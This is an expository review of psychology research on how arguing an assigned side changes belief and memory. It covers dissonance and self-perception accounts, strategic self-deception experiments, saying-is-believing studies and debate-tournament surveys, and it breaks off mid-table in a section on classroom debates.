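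Losch and Cacioppo (1990), in *Cognitive dissonance may enhance sympathetic tonus*, tried to separate arousal from negative feeling. Critics had complained that people associate pills with unpleasant experiences, so a pill might itself affect how they interpret their feelings. Losch and Cacioppo gave participants something other than a pill to blame for their feelings, and concluded that people change their attitudes to reduce negative feeling rather than arousal. This explanation is closer to what Festinger meant, but it does not yet explain why the most uncomfortable essay writers in the large replication were not the ones who changed their minds most.

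The lack of an effect of choice is just as hard for self-perception theory to explain, because an essay that a student had to write reveals little about her opinion. The students in the replication had also firmly opposed higher fees from the start, so they didn't need to infer their opinion from their own behavior. Neither theory easily explains the half-point shift, which appeared whether or not the students felt they had a choice.

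### Change before anyone has argued

Opinions can shift even when people only expect to argue. In *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, Greenwald (1969) asked 50 Ohio State students whether college education should be general or specialized, then arbitrarily assigned each of them a side to defend in short essays. He first had them judge ten one-sentence arguments, five for each side, as valid or invalid on their objective merits. They then gave their opinions, and the experiment ended before anyone wrote an essay. He later had another 48 students judge the same arguments without expecting to write.

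The table gives the average balance of the students' judgments, from -10 (every judgment favors general education) to +10 (every judgment favors specialized education).

| What the students expected to do | Students who preferred general education | Students who preferred specialized education |
|---|---|---|
| Defend their own view | -3.87 | +4.08 |
| Write nothing | -3.44 | +2.00 |
| Defend the opposite view | 0.00 | +1.70 |

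Students normally accepted arguments for their own view and rejected those against it. Those who expected to defend the opposite view mostly stopped doing this and accepted about as many arguments for one side as for the other. The assigned side also affected students' final opinions. After adjusting for their original preferences, students whom Greenwald assigned to defend specialized education favored it about two points more on a scale from 0 to 20 than those he assigned to defend general education, a standardized effect of roughly 0.6.

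These students had not yet argued their side, so they had no arguing of their own to observe, and they had no choice about the task. Self-perception theory and the usual version of dissonance theory therefore give no clear reason for them to change, although Greenwald allowed that people might feel some dissonance in advance. He thought that the assignment had changed how they judged arguments. Alan Elms and Janis had included something like this in their 1965 account of biased scanning, in which the speaker weighs the arguments she finds with an open mind instead of with hostility. Greenwald agreed with the description but objected to the word "biased", because in his experiment the biased students were the ones preparing to defend what they already thought.

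If he was right, some self-persuasion improves people's judgment. Suppose Amara had at first opposed the car ban and given the arguments for it half the weight they deserved. Having to propose the ban might lead her to give them full weight, and her belief would move towards her assigned side because she had become fairer. She might also search one-sidedly, in which case the shift would be part correction and part new error.

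The experiment was small, with only ten to fifteen students in each of the four groups that expected to write, and opinions shifted more in one direction than the other. Students who preferred general education but expected to defend specialized education scored 10.15, compared with 7.57 for similar students who expected to write nothing. Students who preferred specialized education but expected to defend general education scored 13.10, compared with 13.32 for those who expected to write nothing. Greenwald could not tell whether the change came from accepting the assignment, silently rehearsing the essay, or reading the arguments more generously. He also suspected that some students in an earlier version of the experiment had guessed what he was looking for. When he made the purpose less obvious, the assignment still affected students' judgments, but less strongly.

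*The Role of Biased Scanning in Counterattitudinal Advocacy* (1977) reports two experiments on which arguments people choose to hear when preparing to argue against their own view. Participants could listen to material on both sides. When they had time for only half of it, they listened mainly to the arguments they would have to make. When they had time for all of it, they went first to the arguments for what they already believed, as if to protect themselves against the case they were about to present. Offering them more money changed neither what they listened to nor their attitudes, contrary to what Janis had predicted. A debater with fifteen minutes to prepare is also short of time, so she is likely to concentrate on her assigned side, but a lawyer with six months before trial may have time to study both.

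### Believing in order to convince

*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019), the published version of the Munich study, is the best test of strategic self-deception. In its main experiment, 288 people spent ten minutes on fifteen pattern puzzles of the kind used in intelligence tests. Each person belonged to an anonymous group of four. The researchers told half of the participants that they could later earn 15 euros by convincing interviewers, face to face, that they had been among the best two in their group. The other half were not told about the interviews. Everyone then privately stated the probability that they had been in the top two, under a payment rule that made the honest answer the most profitable.

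People who expected to persuade someone put their chance of being in the top two of a group of four at 62.0% on average, compared with 57.8% for the others (*d* = 0.23). The true average was 50%. The difference was only just statistically significant, and was not significant when the researchers left out one unusually pessimistic person. But the gap was larger in a second experiment with 400 people, at 60.8% against 54.4% (*d* = 0.32).

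These participants' beliefs changed before anyone tried to persuade anyone. They became more confident about something they had yet to do and stood to earn money from, whereas Festinger and Carlsmith's participants changed their minds after doing something awkward.

The payments for honesty are weaker evidence than they seem, because the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny. With a 3-euro prize, overstating one's chances by five percentage points costs less than half a cent on average. Someone who planned to boast in the interview might have inflated her private answer to avoid looking like a liar to the experimenter. To check for this, the researchers asked contestants for their beliefs again after the interviews, with no reward for accuracy. About a quarter repeated the figure they had given their last interviewer. These contestants seemed the most eager to look consistent, yet they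 had not become noticeably more overconfident than the rest when they first learned about the interviews. This makes deliberate inflation a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Schwardmann and van der Weele also asked people in the second experiment whether they thought private confidence helped in interviews. The effect was larger among those who thought it did, as expected if people become confident to persuade others, but the difference was significant only at the lenient 10% level. The researchers found no sign that people became confident to feel less guilty about lying or out of wishful thinking.

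To test whether confidence persuades, the researchers gave contestants feedback that was partly luck. Contestants in the top two had a 75% chance of drawing a black ball, which meant good news, and the others had a 25% chance. Chance therefore made some contestants more confident than others of equal ability. In the interview, each contestant spoke one sentence, stating how likely they were to have been in the top two. Each additional percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewer's estimate by about 0.32 points. Most of that effect remained after allowing for the number the contestant stated, so it presumably came from how they said it.

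Self-deception brought only a small benefit, however. If a contestant's confidence rose by four to six points, an interviewer's estimate would rise by only one or two. In the second experiment, contestants who had known about the interviews from the start did no better in them than those who found out later, apparently because the later group had caught up in confidence by then. The researchers also trained some interviewers to spot lies, which should make sincere confidence more useful if von Hippel and Trivers are right. By chance, only seven of the 48 contestants who faced these interviewers received misleading feedback, so the results are weak evidence on that prediction.

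Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who studies reasoning, told Scientific American that "self-deception" is a misleading name because no part of a person sets out to fool another part. This does not affect Schwardmann and van der Weele's result, since they use the term only as a metaphor. Mercier also said that overconfidence may backfire in the long run, which bears on whether the tendency could have evolved because it was useful. The experiment cannot settle that question because it tested overconfidence only in a single interview with a stranger.

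A bigger problem for applying the result to debaters is that the contestants were arguing that they were clever. Most people would like to believe that about themselves, and the contestants could easily find support for it by dwelling on the puzzles they had solved. A debater assigned to argue for higher tariffs has less reason to want her conclusion to be true. Debate judges also know that she did not choose her side, so she doesn't need to convince them that she believes it, although sounding confident might still help her win.

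### Arguments that clash with the speaker's values

People find some of the arguments they think of more persuasive than others. Zakary Tormala, in an account by Stanford Graduate School of Business, gives the example of someone who opposes stricter gun laws and tries to think of why they might be reasonable. Research suggests that this can soften his opposition, but it may work less well if he imagines himself as a person who supports such laws. In three preregistered experiments with 2,734 people, described in *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion*, Catapano, Tormala and Rucker (2019) found that taking the perspective of someone on the other side made participants less receptive to that side, and they changed their attitudes less after producing arguments for it.

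Catapano and colleagues explain this by differences in values. A gun owner who looks for his own reasons to support gun control might think of keeping guns away from his children. If he imagines a typical supporter of gun control, he may come up with reasons that appeal to her but not to him. Their explanation fits the finding that the loss of persuasion was smaller when participants imagined someone who held the opposing view but broadly shared their values.

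The finding shows that a simple count of arguments leaves out how much each one is worth to the person who wrote it. Suppose Amara wrote her five arguments supporting the car ban for an imaginary campaigner whose values she does not share. If they are worth only 0.05 each to her, while her three arguments against the ban are still worth 0.2 each, her log-odds come to -0.35. Her belief in the ban then *falls* to 41%, even though she searched just as one-sidedly as before.

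The weight that people give to the arguments they produce explains better than dissonance or self-perception why it matters whether an imagined speaker shares their values. Dissonance theory seems to predict that arguments further from one's values create a greater clash and so more change. Its defenders could reply that people feel less responsible for what they say when they speak for someone else. Defenders of self-perception could similarly reply that imitating another person reveals little about one's own opinion. But neither reply accounts for the effect of shared values.

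### Where the explanations overlap

Greenwald noted in his 1969 paper that dissonance theory concerns *why* arguing changes people's minds, while his own account concerned *how*. Strategic self-deception is also mainly a theory about why. A person who wants to convince others still needs some way to come to believe her case, and an obvious way is to look for favorable evidence. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel studied this motive and method together in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (2017), giving people a persuasive task and measuring how one-sidedly they handled information. Schwardmann and van der Weele cite the study as evidence that wanting to persuade others can bias what people look for and distort what they believe.

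Biased argument search, together with the change in how people weigh arguments, is the most plausible of the four explanations for someone who argues an assigned side. It doesn't require the speaker to choose the side freely or say anything false, and it fits the shift among students who were simply told to write. A wish to be convincing may add to the effect when the speaker has something to gain, and may start to affect her belief before she prepares any arguments.

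Dissonance could still matter when a speaker feels responsible for misleading someone, as Festinger and Carlsmith's men might have after telling a stranger that an hour of boring tasks would be enjoyable. A debater has less reason to feel guilty if her audience knows that her side was assigned. Self-perception is most plausible when she had no opinion on the motion, for example because it concerned a region she had barely heard of, since she then has little besides her own speech from which to infer what she believes.

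An experimenter could test whether arguing changes belief because people search for arguments on only one side or because they want to convince others. Participants would prepare an assigned side, and then everyone would see the same complete set of arguments for both sides. If one-sided search is responsible, most of the gap in belief between the two groups should close. If people believe their case because they still have to win with it, the gap should remain until the debate is over.

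## Saying-is-believing: how adapting a message to a listener changes the speaker's memory

The students who wrote in favor of higher fees knew from the start which conclusion they had to reach. People also slant what they say without being asked, because they know what the listener thinks. A professor who hears that a colleague likes a new graduate student will probably tell that colleague the more flattering stories about her. In 1978 the psychologists E. Tory Higgins and W. S. Rholes found that speakers who do this come to remember the person as they described them, an effect known as "saying-is-believing".

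### The procedure

Higgins and Rholes's method became the standard one. Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009), in *Shared Reality*, describe how it works:

1. The participant, usually a student, learns that she will describe a man to another volunteer who knows him. She may not use his name, and the listener has to pick him out of a group from her description.
2. The experimenter mentions in passing that the listener likes the man, or that he dislikes him. Chance decides which.
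3. The participant reads a short essay about the man. People are about equally likely to see a virtue or a fault in each passage. In one, he has little contact with others outside business and feels no need to rely on anyone, which could make him independent or aloof.
4. She writes her description. The listener is an invention of the researchers, so nobody reads it except them.
5. After a delay, she writes down as much of the original essay as she can, as exactly as she can.

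Participants described the man more favorably to a listener who liked him. Psychologists call this audience tuning. Their memory of the essay was then biased in the same direction, even when Higgins and Rholes first tested their recall two weeks later. Other participants learned the listener's opinion, read the essay and expected to write a description, but never wrote one. Their recall was not biased towards the listener's opinion, so reading the essay with that opinion in mind was not enough to change what they remembered.

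This differs from counter-attitudinal advocacy. Nobody tells the participant what to conclude, and a neutral description would satisfy the instructions, so the only pressure comes from what she knows about the listener. She has no earlier opinion to argue against, because she has only just heard of the man. Researchers also mainly measure her memory of a text rather than her agreement with a policy. A student who comes to support higher fees may have good reasons, but someone who remembers an essay as kinder than it was has made a mistake, whatever the man is really like. *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories* cites a 1990 study by Constantine Sedikides in which slanted descriptions also affected speakers' personal impressions of the person.

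### Agreeing with a listener one trusts

Higgins and Rholes first attributed the effect to the words that speakers choose. Someone who has called a man stubborn later finds it easier to remember whatever fits that label. Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021) recount that Higgins proposed a different mechanism in 1992, *shared reality*, the experience of seeing something the same way as another person. The participant does not know what to make of the man in the essay, but the listener knows him. When the participant describes him as the listener sees him, she comes to a view that someone else shares, which makes it feel true. She then relies on that view when she tries to remember the essay.

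The two explanations differ on whether something the speaker learns after finishing the description can affect the memory. If only choosing the words changes the memory, nothing learned later should undo that change. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, tested this with 65 students in Cologne, who described "Michael" to "Armin". Ten minutes after they finished, the experimenter told some of them that Armin had recognized Michael from the description and told the others that he had not. In a second experiment, 66 students got no feedback, but Armin was either a student at their own university or a trainee hairdresser. Two raters who did not know the students' groups scored each recalled essay from -5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive).

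| Listener | Recall if he liked Michael | Recall if he disliked Michael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized Michael | 0.84 | -0.63 | 1.47 |
| Did not recognize Michael | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Fellow student | 0.91 | -0.82 | 1.73 |
| Trainee hairdresser | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The two large gaps correspond to standardized effects of about 1.2, and the two small ones are not statistically significant. Yet speakers had slanted their descriptions for all these listeners. They said they trusted the hairdresser's judgment of people a little less than the student's (about 3.9 versus 4.5 on a seven-point scale). Those who trusted Armin more had more biased memories.

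A third experiment, with 127 students, varied both the listener's group and the feedback. The effect was 1.40 for a fellow student who had recognized Michael and 0.08 for one who had not. For the hairdresser it was 0.62 after success, just short of significance, and 0.02 after failure. The feedback result therefore replicated well. The evidence on group membership is weaker, because this experiment found no significant difference between the two kinds of listener. The researchers counted it as a replication because the effect was significant for students and not for hairdressers, but this pattern can easily occur by chance when the true effects are similar.

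The feedback result may have a simpler explanation: when Armin could not recognize Michael, speakers may have reasonably concluded that their description was wrong and stopped relying on it. Echterhoff and colleagues reply that speakers whose listener had failed also trusted his judgment of people less, by more than a point out of seven, which they would have no reason to do if they were only correcting their own description. But a speaker can doubt both the listener and the description. Under either explanation, choosing the words did not commit speakers to believing them.

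Two findings count against a further objection, that speakers are simply learning about Michael from somebody who knows him. Speakers who knew the listener's opinion but wrote nothing showed no bias. In *The Role of Audience Status in Sharing Reality*, students slanted their descriptions of an employee for both a company board member and a student temp. They misremembered the employee only after writing to the temp, whom they trusted more even though the temp knew less about assessing staff.

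Learning from others does seem to matter when several listeners agree. Echterhoff and colleagues' 2009 review describes an experiment in which three listeners with the same opinion biased participants' memory even when they wrote nothing. Agreement among listeners can also produce the bias when they belong to a different group from the speaker. In *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication*, by Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins, German speakers showed the bias after describing a man to three Turkish listeners who all held the same view of him. A single Turkish listener had not produced it in earlier work.

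### Adapting a message for some other reason

In experiments that Echterhoff, Higgins and two colleagues published in 2008, some speakers could earn money by matching their description to the listener's opinion, and others had to entertain the listener by exaggerating. Both groups slanted their descriptions more than speakers who followed the standard procedure, but their memory of the essay did not lean towards the listener's view. They also trusted the listener and their own descriptions less. At a 2024 conference, Wagner and Echterhoff likewise described no effect on memory when speakers slant a message for motives such as money.

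The result fits shared reality theory but doesn't favor it over dissonance and self-perception theories, which also predict less change in a speaker who is paid.

*Shared-Reality Effects on Memory* (Kopietz, Hellmann and colleagues, 2010) reports the experiment closest to assigned-side arguing, with 156 students in Bielefeld. The researchers instructed about half of them to describe Michael positively or negatively to fit the listener's opinion. The rest followed the standard procedure. The instructed students slanted their descriptions much more than the standard group did. In the standard group, memory leaned towards the listener's opinion, with an effect of 0.95. In the instructed group, it leaned slightly the other way, by 0.32, which was not significant. Those figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about -0.76 to 0.12, so even a small lean towards the listener is unlikely.

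The tone of a student's description also predicted the tone of her later recall in the standard group (a correlation of 0.45) but not in the instructed group (-0.01). Kopietz and colleagues checked whether the instructed students might have overcorrected in their recall because they knew their descriptions were slanted. They found that the students who had slanted their descriptions most did not go on to remember the opposite.

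A 2002 study by Alexander Todorov, which Echterhoff and colleagues discuss in their 2005 paper, had a different result. Its speakers were also explicitly told to match the listener's opinion. Their impressions of the person did not shift, but their memories did. Two later experiments, the one in Bielefeld and another from the 2008 series, found no such effect on memory. If Todorov's result is right in some circumstances, people may correct a judgment when they know something has biased it, yet not notice that their memory of the facts is biased too. A lawyer could then weigh a case fairly and still get it wrong because she remembers the documents as she described them in court.

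The Bielefeld result also seems to clash with the large replication of the essay experiments, in which students became slightly more favorable to higher fees even when the experimenter simply told them to write in favor. The difference in tasks may explain this. The essay writers had to think up arguments, and a good argument may go on persuading its author even if she was told to look for it. The people describing Michael only had to make behavior they had just read about sound better or worse, so once they had a reason to disregard that slant, they had no arguments of their own to persuade them.

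### How robust the effect is

Researchers have reproduced the basic effect many times since 1978. According to the 2009 review, it also occurs when people watch a video of someone instead of reading about him, and when they describe a small group instead of one person. In *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* (2025), researchers in Tianjin found it again with the classic procedure. Speakers don't need to know the listener's opinion while they read. Kopietz and colleagues told 37 people the opinion only after they had finished reading and still found an effect of 1.24 on memory. The larger Bielefeld experiment confirmed the finding.

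The size of the effect is less certain. The Cologne experiments had only about sixteen people in each group, so their effects may be inflated, as the effect of choice in small essay experiments seems to have been. The Bielefeld figure of 0.95, from 77 people, may be more accurate. There seems to be no conventional meta-analysis, and the closest substitute is an analysis that Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins ran across the studies in their paper on Turkish listeners. It suggested that the bias grows when the listener is an expert, when several listeners agree and when the speaker actually writes a message. Much of the later evidence comes from Higgins, Echterhoff and their collaborators, so a large replication by an independent team would be useful.

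Small groups also make it hard to show that an effect has disappeared. The effect of 0.08 for a fellow student who failed to recognize Michael is compatible with anything from about -0.6 to 0.8. An experiment of that size could not reliably detect a remaining effect as large as the 0.26 in the essay replication. The Bielefeld experiment is more informative because it had more people and its result leaned away from the listener's attitude.

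Some other findings about when the effect disappears are harder to interpret because the speakers who didn't show it never slanted their descriptions. In *You Are the One I Want to Communicate With!*, only people who found the listener a desirable partner adapted their descriptions to him. In the second experiment by Kopietz and colleagues, 74 students received false feedback on how well they judged other people, and only those who thought they were bad at it adapted their descriptions. These findings show who is inclined to go along with a listener, but not whether the other speakers' memories would have changed if they had slanted their descriptions too.

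### What this suggests about advocates

A competitive debater usually has no listener's opinion to adapt to, since judges are supposed to set their own views aside. But a lawyer may know what a particular judge thinks, and a lobbyist almost certainly knows what a senator thinks. If they adapt what they say to win, they resemble the speakers who adapted their descriptions for money, whose memories seemed unaffected. Adapting to an audience for a prize may therefore change a speaker's memory less than adapting to agree with the audience.

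This applies only to the part of advocacy that involves fitting a message to a listener. A lobbyist who spends a month looking for evidence that the senator will like could still persuade herself through one-sided search. The experiments on Michael didn't test this, because participants had nothing to search.

They also used a stranger whose behavior could be interpreted either way, which made the listener's opinion unusually helpful. An advocate who knows her subject may need that opinion less. *Project P9* of FOR 2812, a German research program, is studying whether a speaker's confident first judgment limits the bias. *Audience tuning effects on communicators’ memory* (Wagner and Echterhoff, 2025) takes up the same question. Reading the material first is apparently not enough to prevent the bias, since the students in Bielefeld who learned the listener's opinion afterwards were just as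 biased as the rest.

Pinelli et al. (2022) had people describe the same person to more than one listener. The speakers' memories later shifted only towards the opinion of a listener who had recognized the person from the description. Advocates also tell their story to several people. Before a trial, a lawyer goes over the facts with her client and her colleagues, whom she may trust and would like to agree with. Those conversations could change how she remembers the facts more than anything she says to the judge in court.

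## Competitive debaters given a side by lot

Everyone at a debating tournament knows that sides are assigned at random, so researchers can study people who argue in earnest without having to deceive them. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments between 2019 and 2021. Two were in person, in Munich and Rotterdam, and two were online, run from Amsterdam and London. The debaters argued 19 motions and filled in 4,854 surveys. A typical participant was about 21, had been debating for more than two years and leaned somewhat to the left.

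The researchers helped pay for the tournaments, and the organizers let them survey debaters after they had prepared and just before they spoke. Any difference between the two sides at that point comes from debaters having known for fifteen minutes which side they had to argue.

### What the researchers measured

In each debate, two teams of two propose a motion and two teams of two oppose it. The debaters took part in four or five rounds, and chance decided their side each time. Events ran in this order:

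1. Before any round began, the debaters answered a baseline survey, which hid a few questions about the coming motions among questions on other topics.
2. The organizers announced a motion, and the teams prepared for fifteen minutes without looking anything up.
3. The debaters spent up to five minutes on a survey.
4. They debated for about an hour.
5. They answered another survey before the adjudicators announced who had won.

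One of the motions was "This House regrets the EU's introduction of freedom of movement". Debaters estimated how likely it was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone. If true, this would help the side proposing the motion. Another statement, that research had found that immigration raises British wages, would help the opposition. The researchers put both kinds of statement on one scale by subtracting a debater's estimate from 100 when the statement favored the opposition. Someone who thought the wage finding 60% likely scored 40, so higher scores always meant beliefs closer to the proposition's case.

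The debaters also estimated the chance that a proposing team would come first in at least half of the *other* rooms debating the same motion. Because this estimate excluded their own room, it measured how strong they thought the proposing side's case was, separately from how skilled they thought they were. Debaters earned money for both estimates under a rule that paid most for honest answers.

Finally, they divided some of the researchers' money between two charities. One was unrelated to the motion, and the other supported one side of it, in this example by campaigning for free movement. They chose from nine splits, which ranged from 7 euros for one charity and nothing for the other to 5 euros for each.

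### The gap between the sides

In the baseline survey, future proposers and future opposers gave almost identical answers about the facts. The table shows how far apart the two groups were later, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Proposers' average minus opposers' average | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual estimates (percentage points) | 7.2 (5.1 to 9.2) | 5.1 (2.6 to 7.5) |
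| Confidence in the proposition's case (percentage points) | 5.9 (4.0 to 7.8) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.5) |
| Donations (steps on the nine-step scale) | 0.10 (-0.09 to 0.29) | 0.20 (0.01 to 0.39) |

The debaters knew their sides had been drawn at random, and a random draw is no evidence about what British people told a pollster. They still came to think that factual claims were more likely to be true if they helped their assigned side.

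The debate did little to bring the sides together. The factual gap fell and the confidence gap rose, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The rise in the confidence gap is also smaller than it looks, because the researchers asked about confidence after the debate only at the online tournaments, where the gap had been 6.9 points beforehand. The study had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, but it could easily have missed a smaller decline.

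The debaters listened to each other. At the online tournaments, they could name an average of 2.8 arguments for the other side before the debate and 3.5 after it. Political differences also shrank. Before debating, people whose politics matched the proposition's side rated factual claims that helped that side 4.6 points likelier to be true than other debaters did. Afterwards, the gap was 1.4 points. All the debaters had just spent an hour arguing for their assigned side, which for many meant arguing against their own politics.

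The gap between the two sides survived an hour of hearing the other case, so one-sided search alone can't easily explain it. The gap also outlasted the debates, so a wish to convince that ends with the debate can't easily explain it either. At the end of the online tournaments' preliminary rounds, on the second day, the researchers repeated the factual questions from the baseline survey. The two sides were still 4.1 points apart on average, and 4.0 points apart when the researchers left out the motion debated that day. Debaters who repeated their baseline answers from memory would have made this gap smaller.

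The evidence on donations is much weaker. Schwardmann and colleagues reported a shift in attitudes in a 2019 version of the paper, which covered only Munich and Rotterdam. The donation gap before the debate was 0.28 steps at those tournaments but -0.02 at the online ones. The researchers suspect that online debaters rushed the donation question, which was the last and most complicated on the form. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

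### Whether the debaters meant it

At the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues randomly varied the prize for an accurate estimate between 5 and 50 euros. If the debaters had been knowingly slanting their answers to fit their side, a larger prize should have made them stop. The factual gap was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The confidence gap fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but the drop could be due to chance.

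The null result for facts is weaker evidence that debaters answered sincerely than the tenfold increase in the prize makes it seem. The comparison is imprecise, so the larger prize could have reduced the factual gap by as much as five points. Debaters would also have lost little money by shading their answers, as was true of the puzzle solvers in Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment. Even with the 50-euro prize, a debater who moved an estimate seven points away from their real belief would lose about 25 cents on average, and only if the researchers picked that question for payment.

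The gap on the second day is better evidence that beliefs had changed. By then the debates were over, so the debaters had little reason to keep defending sides they had drawn the day before. They were also probably not trying to please the researchers. About 19% of those who guessed at the study's purpose came close to the main hypothesis, and leaving them out reduces the factual gap only from 7.2 points to 6.9.

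Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reanalyzed the original data with several alternative statistical models, and the main findings held in all of them. When they adjusted for the debaters' baseline answers, the factual gap was 6.2 points.

Brunetti and colleagues disagree with the original researchers about who moved. Compared with the baseline survey, proposers' factual estimates shifted 9.3 points towards the proposition. Opposers' estimates did not move towards the opposition, and if anything moved 1.5 points towards the proposition. Brunetti and colleagues conclude that only people who argue *for* something persuade themselves. But hearing a motion may make the facts behind it seem more likely to everybody, including its opponents. The adjudicators provide a check on this, because they knew the online motions and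 had no side to defend. Their estimates averaged 54.6, compared with 60.5 for proposers and 51.5 for opposers. By that standard both sides moved, but proposers moved almost twice as far, so it is generous to describe the two shifts as equal, as the original paper does.

### Experience and the size of the effect

Practice seems to reduce the effect on factual beliefs. The factual gap was about 10 points among debaters with less experience and 4 among those with more than the median number of years. It was also smaller among successful debaters than among less successful ones, by nearly as much. But neither experienced nor successful debaters were any less prone to overrate their side's chances in other rooms. Experience was not randomly assigned, so practice may have taught debaters to separate the facts from their case, or people whose beliefs shift easily toward their assigned side may quit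 debating sooner.

Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results with seven laboratory studies in which people had to persuade or negotiate. The average standardized effect was 0.87 in the laboratory and 0.18 at the tournaments, about a fifth as large. The tournament average includes donations, which hardly changed; the effect on factual beliefs alone was 0.26, or 30% of the laboratory average. The laboratory effects may be larger because journals published mainly the studies with large effects, and because researchers can choose topics on which people are likely to change their minds.

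The essay effect that Vaidis and colleagues found was also 0.26, but they compared the essay writers with people who had written about something neutral. The tournament figure is the difference between two groups who had argued opposite sides. If both groups moved equally, each debater shifted by about 0.13, roughly half as far as the students writing about tuition fees.

### How much the arguments explain

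Before each debate, the debaters counted the arguments they had thought of for each side. On average they had almost one more for their own side, an imbalance that the theory of biased argument search predicts. To estimate how much of the gap in beliefs this imbalance accounts for, the researchers multiplied two numbers: how much the assigned side changes the proposition's share of a debater's arguments, and how much that share predicts her belief when her side is held constant.

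Take confidence at the online tournaments. Before the debate, about 57% of a debater's arguments favored her own side, so the proposition's share was roughly 57% among proposers and 43% among opposers, a difference of 14 points. If each extra point of that share goes with 0.23 points of confidence in the proposition's case, the arguments account for

$$14 \times 0.23 \approx 3.2$$

of the 6.9 points separating the two sides. The other 3.7 points come from something else. For all four tournaments together, the results were:

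| Measure | Gap before the debate | Part due to the balance of arguments | Percentage of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual estimates | 7.2 points | 1.0 points | 14% |
| Confidence | 5.9 points | 2.6 points | 44% |
| Donations | 0.11 steps | 0.07 steps | 58% |

The 58% means little, since it is a share of a gap that may not exist. The other two figures make sense together. A debater who has thought of four reasons to regret free movement and two to welcome it has some grounds to expect the proposition to win in other rooms. But those reasons tell her almost nothing about a poll, so they can't easily explain why she changes her estimate of its result. Perhaps she imagines a world in which her case is right and guesses facts to fit it. She may also simply want the facts to be on her side. Either way, one-sided search seems to be only part of the explanation, at least when measured by a count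 of arguments that ignores their quality.

The calculation also assumes that the arguments influence the belief and not the reverse, though someone who has begun to believe her case may find it easier to think of arguments for it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Online Appendix for "Self-Persuasion"*, defend the assumption by noting that the balance of arguments and factual beliefs were almost uncorrelated (0.06) among debaters on the same side. This defense is strange, because the two should be correlated if the arguments did change factual beliefs. The low correlation is better read as another sign that the number of arguments had little effect on those beliefs.

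The theory of strategic self-deception holds that believing one's case may help to win the debate. Debaters whose beliefs fitted their side got slightly higher scores from the adjudicators, but the relationship was significant only at the lenient 10% level. It also appeared for beliefs that debaters held before they knew their side, so it may show that people speak better for a position they already find plausible, rather than that they gain an advantage by talking themselves into it. Brunetti and colleagues could not check the result because the debaters' scores are private.

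### Adjudicators' predictions and differences between motions

The adjudicators at the online tournaments expected the bias. Schwardmann and colleagues paid them for accurate predictions of each side's average answers. They predicted gaps between the sides of 10.5 points on facts and 7.7 points on confidence, and the actual gaps were 7.8 and 7.2. They also wrongly predicted a gap in donations. The separate questions about each side may have hinted at a difference, and it is easier to predict bias in other people than to notice one's own. But most adjudicators are experienced debaters, so the effect seems to persist among people who know about it.

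It is less clear whether they could predict which motions would produce the largest gaps. Their predictions correlated with the actual gaps at 0.36 for factual beliefs and 0.43 for confidence, but with only ten motions, correlations of that size often arise by chance.

The gaps did vary a lot between motions. Here are standardized effects before the debate for four of them:

| Motion | Facts | Confidence | Donations |
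|---|---|---|---|
| Take over unoccupied private homes during a housing shortage | -0.28 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Weaken unions and labor protection in an economic crisis | 0.15 | -0.29 | -0.48 |
| Regret the EU's freedom of movement | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Use private military companies against terrorism | 0.83 | -0.13 | -0.09 |

Some of the variation between motions is noise, since each motion had far fewer debaters than the whole study. The researchers estimate that real differences account for 62% of that variation on facts and 39% on confidence. A motion that moved people strongly on one measure was no more likely than other motions to move them on another. The result of a study with a single topic and a single question, like many of the older experiments, could therefore depend heavily on which topic and question it used.

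The debaters had also all chosen debating as a hobby. They are used to treating a side as part of a game, and the results by experience suggest that novices' factual beliefs would shift more. The follow-up took place on the second day of a weekend tournament, so it did not measure whether any shift lasted into the following month.

### Debates in the classroom

Classroom studies follow people for longer, and most of their participants did not choose to debate. But their measures are cruder, and nobody pays the students for accuracy.

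Emily Lilly, a biologist at the Virginia Military Institute, noticed that after debates in her environmental science course, 83% of students agreed with the side she had given them. *Assigned Positions for In-Class Debates Influence Student Opinions* (Lilly, 2012) describes the next round of debates, for which she also polled the class beforehand. She assigned students to sides by laboratory section and surname, without looking at their opinions. Of the 90 students who attended every session, 41% agreed with their side before the debate and 77% a week after it. By her figures, about 40 students switched to their assigned side and about eight switched away from it.

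The size of this shift is surprising because Lilly had told every student to research both sides and write up the three best justifications for each, with rebuttals. She had also told them that nobody would win and that their opinions need not match their side. Unequal research is therefore less likely than usual to explain the shift. But the students heard much more of their own case. They spent three sessions of 15 to 20 minutes discussing it with their team, while a single classmate usually presented each opposing argument in under a minute.

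A yes-or-no question can also make a small change look large, because a student who was almost undecided may switch answers after only a slight change of opinion. Agreement rose from 31% to 88% on organic farming but stayed at 76% on nuclear power. With only 12 to 19 students per topic, these differences are very uncertain. The students may also have wanted to seem consistent in front of a teacher who had just watched them argue.

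Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, randomly assigned 203 participants, mostly students, to defend their own view or the opposite one on issues such as abortion law, and followed them for two to six weeks. Some debated a partner by text chat, and others only wrote. Part of their pay depended on making the better argument while convincing judges that they really held the view, so the task was more like acting than a tournament speech is.

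Those who wrote for the opposite side moved 0.91 standard deviations towards it, and those who debated for it moved 0.61. Some movement would happen anyway, because a person who starts at the end of a five-point scale can only move inwards. The fairer test is how much further they moved than people who had defended their own view:

| Extra movement from arguing the opposite side | Immediately | Weeks later |
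|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.78 | 0.78 |
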